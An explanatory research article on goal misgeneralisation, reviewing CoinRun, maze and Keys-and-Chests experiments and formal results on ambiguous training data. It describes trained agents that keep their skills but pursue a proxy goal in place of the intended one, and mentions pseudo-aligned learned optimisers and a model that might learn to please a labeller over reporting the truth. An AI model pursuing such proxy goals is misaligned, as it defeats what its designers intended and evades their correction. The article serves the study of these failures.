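# Ambiguous training data and goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun and other standard examples

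## How the agents are trained, and the question their failures raise

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system, in a situation unlike those in its training, keeps its skills but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designers intended. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

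### One level of CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the program that chooses what to do, and the *environment* is what it acts on, here the game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game designed at the AI company OpenAI. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, and the fixed and moving obstacles in between kill the character on contact.

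At each time step the agent receives an *observation*, a 64 by 64 pixel colour image with the character at its centre, and responds with an *action*, such as a step or a jump. The *reward* is the score for that step. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, it is 10 when the character touches the coin and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt at a level, which ends when the character dies or reaches the coin or, in the original game, after 1,000 steps.

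The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here the policy is a neural network, which uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the picture into a probability for each possible action. The networks in the CoinRun experiment have no memory, so the same picture always yields the same probabilities.

Training looks for a policy with a high expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for slightly less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (the discount factor) is a number just below 1, the return is

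G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In CoinRun at most one of these terms is nonzero. An episode's return is 10γᵀ if the character takes the coin at step T, and 0 if it dies. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and say that an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps, depending on the level. The return is therefore about 9.5 for a coin taken at step 50 and about 6.1 for one taken at step 500. Training favours policies that reach the coin alive and quickly, whatever their style, route or reason for going right.

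The training method, proximal policy optimisation, uses an *actor*, which is the policy itself, and a *critic*, which estimates from an observation how much return is still to come. In each round, the agent plays for a while under its current policy. The training program then compares the results of each action with the critic's prediction and adjusts the weights to make actions more probable if they turned out better than predicted, and less probable if they turned out worse. A limit on the size of each adjustment keeps the policy from changing abruptly. In the standard settings for CoinRun and related games, each round gathers a total of about 65,000 steps of play from 256 copies of the game running in parallel, so a full run of 200 million steps takes roughly 3,000 rounds.

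This procedure never gives the agent an instruction such as "fetch the coin". The reward affects the agent only through adjustments to its weights, which stop when training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that the agent's actions no longer depend on the training objective after that. An agent that runs past the coin in a later test receives no reward, but this does not change what it does on the next level.

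### Why the levels vary

An agent that plays the same few levels thousands of times can more or less memorise them and score well without learning any skill that carries over to new levels. To find out how common this is, Cobbe and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The results below are for the stronger of the two network designs they compared.

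| Levels in the training set | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agent mastered nearly all of them but failed a third of the new levels, a gap that the training score alone would not have shown.

CoinRun needs thousands of levels, too many to draw by hand, so it uses *procedural generation*. A program builds each level from a random number, within rules that the designers set, and the supply is practically endless. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 games, the first of which was CoinRun. They objected that in older test games, such as the Atari collection, agents kept meeting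 nearly identical situations, so nobody could tell whether a good agent had learned a skill or approximately memorised a path.

In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels in a fixed order, so that each episode began at the first level and moved on to the next only after a success. The agents became competent at the early levels of most games, but when the researchers then drew the levels at random, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about the game in general. Across the suite, agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 different levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

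This history explains why Langosco and colleagues chose Procgen for their experiments. An agent that has merely memorised its levels fails on a changed level and shows no competent behaviour from which to infer a goal. They list a training environment diverse enough to produce robust skills among the preconditions of goal misgeneralisation. CoinRun's generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the position of the crates, and the position and type of the obstacles, but it leaves the coin at the far right.

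### Failing with and without competence

In the memorisation tests, the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones and differed from them only in the ways the old ones differed from each other. Langosco and colleagues, however, moved the coin, so they tested the agent on a kind of level that the training generator never produced. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards.

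An agent that does badly under a distribution shift may get stuck, act at random or walk into the first obstacle, which is a *capability failure*. It may instead clear every obstacle as skilfully as before on its way to the wrong place, which is goal misgeneralisation. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to achieve both in training and in the new setting. In CoinRun, this is to collect the coin. Reaching the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, meaning another goal that calls for the same or nearly the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

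The two failures can produce the same score, since an agent that dies at the first saw and an agent that runs past the coin both get 0. For this reason, Mikulik (2019) argued against treating robustness as a single quantity in *2-D Robustness*, a short note that came out of the work with Hubinger. He proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", and concluded that more robustness is not always better, because people might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation than to pursue the wrong objective competently. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the failures for a similar reason. They argue that an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure his axes, and this is still a problem.

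Goal misgeneralisation also differs from the more familiar problem of a badly written reward. The *specification* is the reward function or scoring rule as written, including the scores it assigns in situations that never came up in training. In CoinRun it awards 10 for touching the coin, wherever the coin lies, so it covers levels with the coin in the middle even though training contained none. When the specification is at fault, an agent scores highly for doing something unwanted. In goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues note, the agent scores poorly on the reward function used to train it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it as something that can happen even when the designers have specified the reward correctly.

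Goal misgeneralisation is possible because two policies can do equally well on the training levels and then behave differently on a new one. Which policy emerges from training depends partly on chance, such as the network's random initial weights, and partly on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and training method to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

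### What "goal" means here, and where the term came from

In this literature, "goal" describes how an agent behaves. A CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the right-hand end if, on new levels, it acts as though it is competently trying to get there. The agent need not have a desire or represent the right-hand end anywhere in its network. Shah and colleagues say this explicitly about their own definition, which they base on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims.

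The earlier literature also had a more demanding notion of a goal. Hubinger and colleagues were chiefly concerned with networks that learn, through training, to run their own search, considering possible actions or plans and picking those that rank high on an objective stored inside the network. They called this inner objective the *mesa-objective*, and the criterion that guides training the *base objective*. They separately defined a *behavioural objective* as the one a system appears from outside to be optimising. Mesa-objectives and behavioural objectives need separate names because something can behave as if it had an objective without running a search, as a bottle cap does when it keeps water in the bottle. A purely behavioural goal can also be uninformative, because one can credit any object with the goal of doing exactly what it does.

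The same work contains a thought experiment that is an early version of the CoinRun problem. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training happen to be red, so a reward for reaching something red would have produced the same scores. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors or, just as reliably, to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues called an agent that goes to the red objects *pseudo-aligned*, and they observed that its capabilities would have generalised but its objective would not.

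A year later, Hubinger (2020) provided a name for the behavioural failure, whatever the network does internally. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* separated "objective robustness" from "capability robustness". An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even outside the training distribution. It is objective robust if the best way of pursuing that objective would also be acceptable under the objective it was trained on. The 2021 version of the CoinRun work, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used these terms and described agents that keep their capabilities but pursue the wrong objective as "objective robustness failures".

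In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues call the phenomenon "goal misgeneralization", a term they credit to Rohin Shah. They say they adopted it to avoid confusion with reward misspecification and to avoid having two terms for one thing. The definition hardly changed, except that "goal" replaced "objective". They also state that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address an inner search of the kind that worried Hubinger and colleagues, and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without one.

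A drawback of the newer name, "misgeneralisation", is that it suggests the agent drew the wrong lesson from its training, and hence that the training contained a right one. But in CoinRun's training levels, an agent that fetched the coin and one that ran to the right-hand end would have done the same thing and earned the same reward.

Did the agent acquire a wrong goal? Or did its training leave the matter open?

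The first question is about the trained agent, and one can investigate it by watching what the agent does on new levels. The second is about the training data, and one could in principle settle it by inspecting the levels and the reward function before any agent had played them. Both answers can be yes. In the paper that presents CoinRun as a case of goal misgeneralisation, Langosco and colleagues also describe the relation between situation and reward in the training levels as underspecified.

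## What the CoinRun and maze agents did

Langosco and colleagues adapted three games from the Procgen suite to find out which goal an agent learns in training. In each game, two goals lead to the same play, or nearly the same, until one feature of the levels changes. Their standard training run used 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the trained agent on changed levels without further training, which researchers call a *zero-shot* test.

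| Experiment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Collect the coin | Reach the right-hand end | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place |
| Maze | Reach the cheese | Reach the upper right corner | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests |

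### CoinRun with the coin moved

The coin was always by the right-hand wall in training, so an agent pursuing either goal would have played the same way. Touching the coin also ended the episode, so the agent had hardly any experience of standing at the wall while the coin was somewhere else.

For the test, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places and left the rest of the game, including the reward, unchanged. The agent got past the obstacles as capably as before. It sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level.

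In videos that Shah and colleagues published of their own version of the experiment, the agent dodges monsters, passes the coin, and then plays on until the episode times out with a reward of zero. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) also repeated the experiment. Their paper, *CoinRun*, shows an agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Neither being in a hurry nor the coin being off the screen can explain why that agent missed it.

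One could object that CoinRun's training levels rarely reward going left, so the agent may never have learned to turn back, which would make its behaviour at the wall partly a capability failure. This objection is weaker for coins the agent passed on its way, because reaching a coin on a ledge ahead takes a well-timed jump, and the agent had been making such jumps throughout training.

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare the moved-coin test with a simpler way to make a CoinRun agent fail. They changed the contrast of the agent's visual input, and its skills did not carry over. They also separated capability failures from goal failures when counting outcomes in the moved-coin test. An episode counted as a capability failure if the agent reached neither the coin nor the end, and as a goal failure if it missed the coin but reached the end.

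The researchers also ran the test on a CoinRun agent that another group had trained and published. That agent also went to the right-hand end and ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, so the result was probably not an accident of one training run. This test doesn't show whether the proxy is better described as "reach the wall" or "keep moving right". A later test, with a wall that the character can pass through, helps to settle that question.

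### Coins taken by accident

The count of outcomes separates the failures by type but groups all the successes together, even though some are accidental. A character that crosses the level from left to right passes the coin wherever it lies. In the version that Shah and colleagues built, the program picks a horizontal position and drops the coin there until it lands on something solid, which may well be the surface the character is about to run along. An agent that is not pursuing coins will therefore still collect many of them.

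A raw success rate counts coins the agent took by accident along with any it pursued. To separate the two, one has to estimate how many coins the agent would have taken if it had ignored them, then check whether it took more. Three groups have made this comparison in different ways and got slightly different answers.

Langosco and colleagues used a baseline with an invisible coin. An agent cannot steer towards a coin it cannot see, so it collects one only by accident. With a visible coin, their agent did slightly better than this baseline. The coin may have attracted the agent weakly, perhaps only when it lay close to the agent's path. Alternatively, the agent may simply have moved a little differently when it saw a coin, because in training a visible coin always meant that the end of the level was near. The difference was small and is consistent with their description of an agent that generally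 ignores the coin.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind made a similar comparison using a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and about 100 million training levels instead of 100,000. They trained ten agents from different random starting points, kept the best-performing weights from each run, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents trained with the coin at the far right earned nearly identical average rewards whether or not the coin was visible. The researchers concluded that these agents got their rewards by hitting the coin at random on the way to the end of the level.

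The comparison is strong because the same agents play with the same skills both times, and only the visibility of the coin differs. If the agents took the coin in about half the episodes, then with 10,000 episodes chance would shift the success rate by roughly half a percentage point, before any allowance for differences among the ten agents. A tendency to move towards the coin could go unnoticed if its effect were that small, but one that regularly changed the agents' routes would show up in the success rate unless it made them miss as many coins as it gained. The result also shows that the failure does not depend on a lack of memory or a shortage of training levels.

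Armstrong and colleagues compared their agent with a scripted player instead of using an invisible coin. They trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, as in the original experiment, and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. The script, which switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right, took it in 55.50%.

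The ordinary agent's 59.13% is little evidence that it seeks the coin, since a script that ignores the screen does almost as well. The same researchers also trained an agent further on levels with moved coins, replacing the game's own score with an estimated reward for reaching the coin. That agent collected the coin 71.70% of the time, only about 16 percentage points more often than the script. The ordinary agent's rate is less than a quarter of the way from the script's to that agent's.

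Armstrong and colleagues think the remaining 3.63 points may have arisen simply because the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap, since chance would typically account for a difference of about 0.3 points if the script played as many levels as the agent. Arithmetic supports their explanation. A player's success rate is the share of levels in which it gets as far as the coin, multiplied by the share of those in which it touches the coin. If the agent and the script touched the same share of the coins they got to, the agent would need to get to the coin only 6.5% more often than the script to produce the whole gap (59.13 ÷ 55.50 ≈ 1.065). A trained agent could easily manage that against a script that runs blindly into hazards.

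For the same reason, comparing the agent with the script is a poor way to detect a weak interest in the coin. The trained agent differs from the script in skill as well as in what it can see, and the difference in skill could produce the gap between them or hide a larger one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore also watched the agent play, and saw it continue past the coin and stay at the wall. Their percentage also does not replicate the original result. They note that the two differ considerably, and that one of the original researchers confirmed that the two groups had used different baselines.

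DeepMind's comparison is the best evidence of the three that an agent trained in this way can collect coins without pursuing them at all. This may not be true of every CoinRun agent, since the slight advantage that Langosco and colleagues found could mean that some are weakly drawn to a visible coin. Even so, running to the right explains nearly all the coins that any of these agents took. Agents that had encountered even a few moved coins in training behaved quite differently.

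### The maze with the cheese in the corner

CoinRun is an awkward test of goals because the game mostly requires going right. Reaching a fixed place in a maze is harder because the route is different every time.

In the ordinary Procgen maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a modified version in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the ordinary game. This reversed their CoinRun experiment, in which they trained on the standard levels and altered the test. The goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the upper right corner both fitted the training mazes perfectly, but they usually led to different places in the test mazes.

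On the ordinary mazes, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner, where the cheese had been during training. It could still find its way to that corner in new mazes, where a memorised sequence of moves would have run it into a wall.

Such behaviour is fairly easy to interpret because of how the mazes are built. The program uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with separate cells and removes the walls between them in random order, leaving any wall whose removal would create a loop, so the finished maze has exactly one route between any two squares. From the start, the routes to the cheese and to the corner run together for a while. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, an agent heading for the corner will collect it by accident, just as the CoinRun agent collects coins. Otherwise, the two routes usually fork, and the agent's turn there is evidence about what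 it is heading for.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents at such forks, which they call decision squares. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the upper right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In some others it passed the cheese and went to the corner, and in a few it reached neither.

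Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes. It used three measurements: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. That is odd for an agent planning a route, because cheese just behind a wall can be many steps away. They took this as a sign that seeing cheese nearby prompts the agent to go for it, and concluded that the network pursues more than one goal depending on the circumstances.

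The agent that Mini and colleagues studied had a different training set from the agent that ignored the cheese, so the two findings are compatible. In its training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere within a five-by-five block of squares at the upper right, not always in the corner. An agent that went to the corner and stopped would have missed the cheese in many of those mazes, so training rewarded the agent for reaching the right region and then responding to cheese at short range.

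A policy of heading for the upper right and taking any nearby cheese would have done very well in those mazes. In a test, an agent following it would go to the cheese when the cheese was near and to the corner otherwise, which is roughly what Mini and colleagues observed. They report mostly consistent results for more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese in other regions, so the mixture is not peculiar to one network. The experiment with the cheese fixed in the corner is still the clearer example of a proxy displacing the intended goal. The five-by-five version shows that a little variation in training can produce an agent that neither "wants the cheese" nor "wants the corner" adequately describes.

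Both maze agents chose between an object and a place. In another of the original maze experiments, the agent had to choose between two objects, one of the right colour and one of the right shape. That experiment gives more evidence about inductive bias than about the two goals discussed here.

### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is a means to the intended one. Langosco and colleagues built the environment from the Procgen game Heist, based on a suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze of keys and chests and picks up any key it reaches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns a reward.

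The number of chests an agent can open is the number of keys or the number of chests, whichever is smaller. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. With small numbers for illustration:

| | Keys | Chests | Most chests the agent can open | Keys it needs for that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Test | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

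Keys are scarce in training, so collecting every one is good play throughout the episode. Suppose a level has K keys and 2K chests, and the agent has opened n chests so far. It has used n keys and can hold at most K − n, while 2K − n chests remain shut. The shut chests outnumber the keys in hand by at least K, so the agent never has enough keys during training.

At test, an agent that keeps collecting keys inevitably ends up in such situations. Once it has as many keys as the level has chests, it can open every chest, and collecting more keys wastes time. An agent pursuing the intended goal would then stop collecting and go to the remaining chests.

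Langosco and colleagues report that the trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The detour reduces the agent's return because rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. A chest 20 steps away is worth 98.0% of its full reward, but if the agent first takes 100 steps to collect useless keys, the same chest is worth 88.7%, about a tenth less.

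The game displays the keys in the agent's inventory at the top right of the picture, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them while chests remained unopened. This behaviour fits an agent that pursues keys, but getting stuck on something it can never reach is also a sign of capability failure. The average reward was much lower at test than in training. This drop is hard to interpret as a measure of goal misgeneralisation because it combines the effects of unnecessary detours and getting stuck, and because the maximum reward also depends on how many keys and chests the levels contain.

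The proxy is harder to state here than in the other two experiments. In CoinRun and the corner-cheese maze, an agent that cared only about the proxy would have earned full reward in training. Here, an agent that cared only about picking up keys could collect every key, never go near a chest, and earn nothing. An agent whose goal was to hold as many keys as possible would have a reason to avoid chests, since opening one uses up a key. Training rewarded neither policy, so Langosco and colleagues include chests in their description of the learned goal: "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests".

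Collecting keys for their own sake therefore differs too much from good play in training to count as a proxy goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) also found the proxy in Keys and Chests hard to define, and instead counted the keys the agent was carrying.

A better candidate is a mixed goal that gives one point for each key collected and one for each chest opened. In the training level with 4 keys and 8 chests, the maximum score on this goal is 8, which requires collecting all 4 keys and opening 4 chests. The same behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, apart from some differences in the order of visits. In the test level with 8 keys and 4 chests, the maximum mixed score is 12, which requires collecting all 8 keys and opening all 4 chests. An agent with this goal would make the unnecessary trips that the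 researchers saw.

In CoinRun, an agent that pursues the proxy and misses the coin gets 0 instead of 10. In Keys and Chests, an agent with the mixed goal would still open every chest if it had time. It can therefore open as many chests as an agent with the intended goal, and do worse only because it is slower or the episode runs out. The evidence that its goal is different comes mainly from its route, and much less from its score.

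## When training data fit more than one goal

Training data are ambiguous between two goals when the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. CoinRun's levels are too complex to check for this by hand, but the whole calculation is possible for a much smaller game.

### A five-cell corridor

A hypothetical corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts in cell 3 and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. The agent can see a coin in one of these two end cells. In training, the coin is always in cell 5.

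The intended goal gives 1 point for ending the episode on the coin, and the proxy goal gives 1 point for ending it in cell 5. Both ends are two steps from the start, so we can ignore discounting when comparing the goals.

In training, going right is the best policy under either goal. Bad policies also earn the same reward under both goals. Going left earns 0, and picking an end at random earns ½ on average. The training program works only with the rewards, so swapping one goal for the other would not change any of its numbers, and with the same random seed it would produce an identical network.

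The goals come apart when the coin is in cell 1:

| Policy | Coin on the right: coin goal | Coin on the right: right-end goal | Coin on the left: coin goal | Coin on the left: right-end goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always go left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Go away from the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the coin is always on the right in training, an agent that always goes right and an agent that goes to the coin both earn 1 point. Now suppose the designers put the coin on the left in a share α of the training levels and reward the agent for reaching it. The agent that always goes right earns 0 in those levels and 1 in the rest, so it averages 1 − α, while the agent that goes to the coin still earns 1. The average for always going right is 0.98 if α is 2% and 0.5 if α is 50%.

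### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this idea into a general definition. Their paper is mainly about training AI systems to report their beliefs honestly, but the definition applies to any trained agent. They represent the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. The agent's decisions and the utility, or score, have separate nodes. A distribution shift changes how some variables, such as the coin's position, get their values.

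Let S be the set of distributions available in training, U the training objective and Ũ another utility function. The training environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if they have the same optimal policies for every distribution in S. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*. In the corridor, S contains one distribution, with the coin always in cell 5, and going right is optimal for both goals.

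The definition applies to a particular pair of goals. The corridor levels are ambiguous between the coin and the right-hand end, but not between the coin and the left-hand end. The definition also compares only optimal policies. Suppose a third goal gives 1 point for ending in cell 5 and half a point for entering cell 4 for the first time. It has the same optimal policies in training as the coin goal, but it also rewards an agent that enters cell 4 and then turns back. The data are ambiguous between these two goals, even though training could go differently depending on which one supplied the reward.

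Ambiguity does no harm if the two goals also agree everywhere else. Friedl and colleagues therefore add a second condition, *substantial divergence*. Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal under U. They do not quantify "very". In the corridor with the coin on the left, every optimal policy for reaching the right-hand end earns 0 out of a possible 1 on the coin goal, so the divergence is as large as possible.

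Their definition of goal misgeneralisation has two parts. First, the agent must be "robustly capable" on the training distributions with respect to U, meaning its policy is exactly optimal on each. Second, on the new distributions its policies must be optimal for some other utility Ũ and very suboptimal for U. The second part excludes capability failures, since an agent that gets stuck is not pursuing Ũ well either.

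The definition requires exact optimality, which is an idealisation. Even the best CoinRun agents fail about 2% of levels, so none strictly qualifies. The definition also excludes an agent that always goes right in a corridor where the coin is on the left in 2% of training levels, because it misses the coin in those levels.

The definition also covers cases where training is not ambiguous between U and Ũ. For example, an agent might learn to fetch the coin from either end of a grey corridor, but then always go right in a blue one. This agent meets both conditions, even though its training data clearly favoured the coin over the right-hand end.

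### Why ambiguity makes misgeneralisation possible

Friedl and colleagues connect ambiguity to misgeneralisation in their Lemma 1. The lemma assumes that the training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for U on the training distributions. If the training environment is ambiguous between U and a Ũ that diverges substantially from U, the strategy may output an agent that misgeneralises.

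The proof constructs such an agent by taking one that pursues Ũ optimally on every distribution, inside and outside training. Because of the ambiguity, whatever is optimal for Ũ on a training distribution is also optimal for U, so the strategy may output this agent. Because of the divergence, the agent does very badly on U on some distribution while still pursuing Ũ optimally. That distribution must lie outside training, since the agent is optimal for U on all the training distributions, so the agent misgeneralises there. In the corridor, this is the agent that always goes right.

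The lemma depends on the assumption that training "may output any" optimal agent. In the formal version, Friedl and colleagues say that a strategy is indifferent between two agents if it may output either "for all the developers know". The lemma is therefore about what developers can rule out. It does not predict that CoinRun agents will run to the right-hand end, or give any probability that they will. A given training program with a given random seed produces one network, and it might produce a coin-seeker every time. If the developers knew this, the assumption would fail and the lemma would no longer apply.

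The paper's own example shows that ambiguity can be hard to remove. An agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the data fit both "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give". The two goals differ on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice. In the corridor, the designers can separate the goals by putting the coin on the left and rewarding the agent for reaching it. But the code examples that would separate the goals are the ones the engineer cannot label reliably.

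### Levels that tell the goals apart

Friedl and colleagues' definition of ambiguity requires two goals to have identical sets of optimal policies, which is stricter than necessary for deciding whether training discourages a proxy goal. In a corridor with a coin at each end, going left and going right are both optimal for the coin goal, while only going right is optimal for the proxy goal of reaching the right-hand end. The two sets differ, so the level is not ambiguous by their definition. However, an agent that pursues the right-hand end still earns full reward, so training on this level does not discourage the proxy goal.

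Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a one-sided notion that covers this case. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than C. The corridor with the coin on the left is C-distinguishing for every C below 1, because always going right falls short by 1.

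They call such levels "possibly" distinguishing, because some agents that pursue the proxy may still do well in them. Suppose the coin is on the left and a wall blocks the way to the right-hand end. No policy can reach the right-hand end, so every policy is trivially optimal for an agent whose only goal is to get there. That agent might go left to the coin or stay put for ever, and training penalises it only for staying put.

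Every level is one kind or the other when C is 0, but some levels can be neither when C is larger. If useless trips for keys reduce an agent's return by a tenth in a level of Keys and Chests, the level is distinguishing for C = 0.05 but neither kind for C = 0.5. Choosing a large C therefore excludes from the analysis proxies that reduce the return only slightly.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use these classes to describe the move from training to deployment. A share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. The original CoinRun and maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues correspond to α = 0. An α near 0 combined with a β near 1 is dangerous because pursuing the proxy barely reduces the agent's reward until after deployment.

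### How rare distinguishing levels can go unnoticed

If α is even slightly above 0, the policy with the highest training score pursues the intended goal wherever the two goals conflict. But training seldom finds that policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by assuming that training may produce any policy whose average return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is within a tolerance ε of the maximum.

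Their Theorem 1 states that if α is no larger than ε, some policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return on the intended goal there. To prove this, they choose a policy level by level:

1. In each C-distinguishing level, it follows a way of pursuing the proxy that falls more than C short on the intended goal. The definition guarantees that there is one.
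2. In every other level, it follows any optimal way of pursuing the proxy. If the level is non-distinguishing, this is also optimal for the intended goal.

In training, this policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels, so its average loss is at most α, within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is more than βC.

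In the corridor, let α be 0.02 and ε be 0.05. An agent that always goes right earns an average return of 0.98 in training, above the 0.95 needed to pass. If the coin is on the left in every deployment level, the agent's average return falls to 0. If training uses 100,000 levels and the tolerance is 0.01, as many as 1,000 levels can have the coin on the left, and an agent that ignores the coin in all of them still passes.

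The theorem assumes the worst case, in which the proxy policy loses all the return in the distinguishing levels. If it loses an average fraction L of the return in those levels, its training loss is α × L, and it passes whenever this is no more than ε. The CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed about 41% of the moved coins. If 2% of training levels had moved coins, a similar agent's success rate would fall by about 0.8 percentage points (0.02 × 0.41), which is less than the 2% of levels that well-trained CoinRun agents fail anyway.

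By this reasoning, training with the coin moved in 2% of levels could easily still produce an agent that ignores the coin. Langosco and colleagues found, however, that moving the coin this often greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. The two are consistent because the theorem shows only that a badly behaved policy exists within the tolerance, alongside many others, including policies that seek the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralisation and do not model inductive bias.

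Raising α above ε does not guarantee success either. If α is 0.10 and ε is 0.05, an agent that always goes right fails to meet the standard, but one that goes right in half of the coin-left levels loses exactly 0.05 and passes. More generally, an agent in the corridor can pursue the proxy in a share ε/α of the distinguishing levels and still pass. If the levels where it does so share a feature that is common in deployment, such as wall colour, the agent could fail often there.

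### Three grades of ambiguity

The size of α relative to ε separates three situations, which differ in how much the training reward counts against the proxy.

| Grade | Corridor with a tolerance of 0.05 | Training score of always going right |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly ambiguous data | Coin never on the left | 1, tied for the best |
| Data with rare distinguishing cases | Coin on the left in 2% of levels | 0.98, within the tolerance |
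| Data that settle the matter | Coin on the left in half the levels | 0.5, far outside the tolerance |

When the data are strictly ambiguous, more levels of the same kind or longer training cannot make the intended goal score higher than the proxy. Critics are right that nothing in training made either goal wrong in such cases, which include standard CoinRun training and the maze with the cheese always in the corner. Keys and Chests is nearly as ambiguous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe their training levels, which have 3 keys and 10 chests, as "approximately non-distinguishing".

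The same criticism fails when there are rare distinguishing cases. Some training episodes give less reward to an agent that pursues the proxy, so an agent that learns the proxy anyway has missed evidence in its data. How much evidence it can miss depends on the tolerance, which is a property of the training run, not the levels. The same levels can therefore allow the proxy in a short run but rule it out in a more thorough one. In one of their maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that much longer training made agents slightly more robust to goal misgeneralisation. Another way to use rare cases is minimax-regret training, which selects levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return.

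Data can settle the choice between two goals and still leave others open. Mini and colleagues studied agents trained in mazes with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block. Those mazes were strong evidence against a pure corner goal, but much weaker evidence against the mixed behaviour that the agents learned. It is always possible to construct another goal that fits the data, such as "reach the coin in the training levels and the right-hand end everywhere else" in CoinRun. Any claim that data have settled the matter therefore needs a list of the goals under consideration, and people leave goals like this one out because they seem too contrived.

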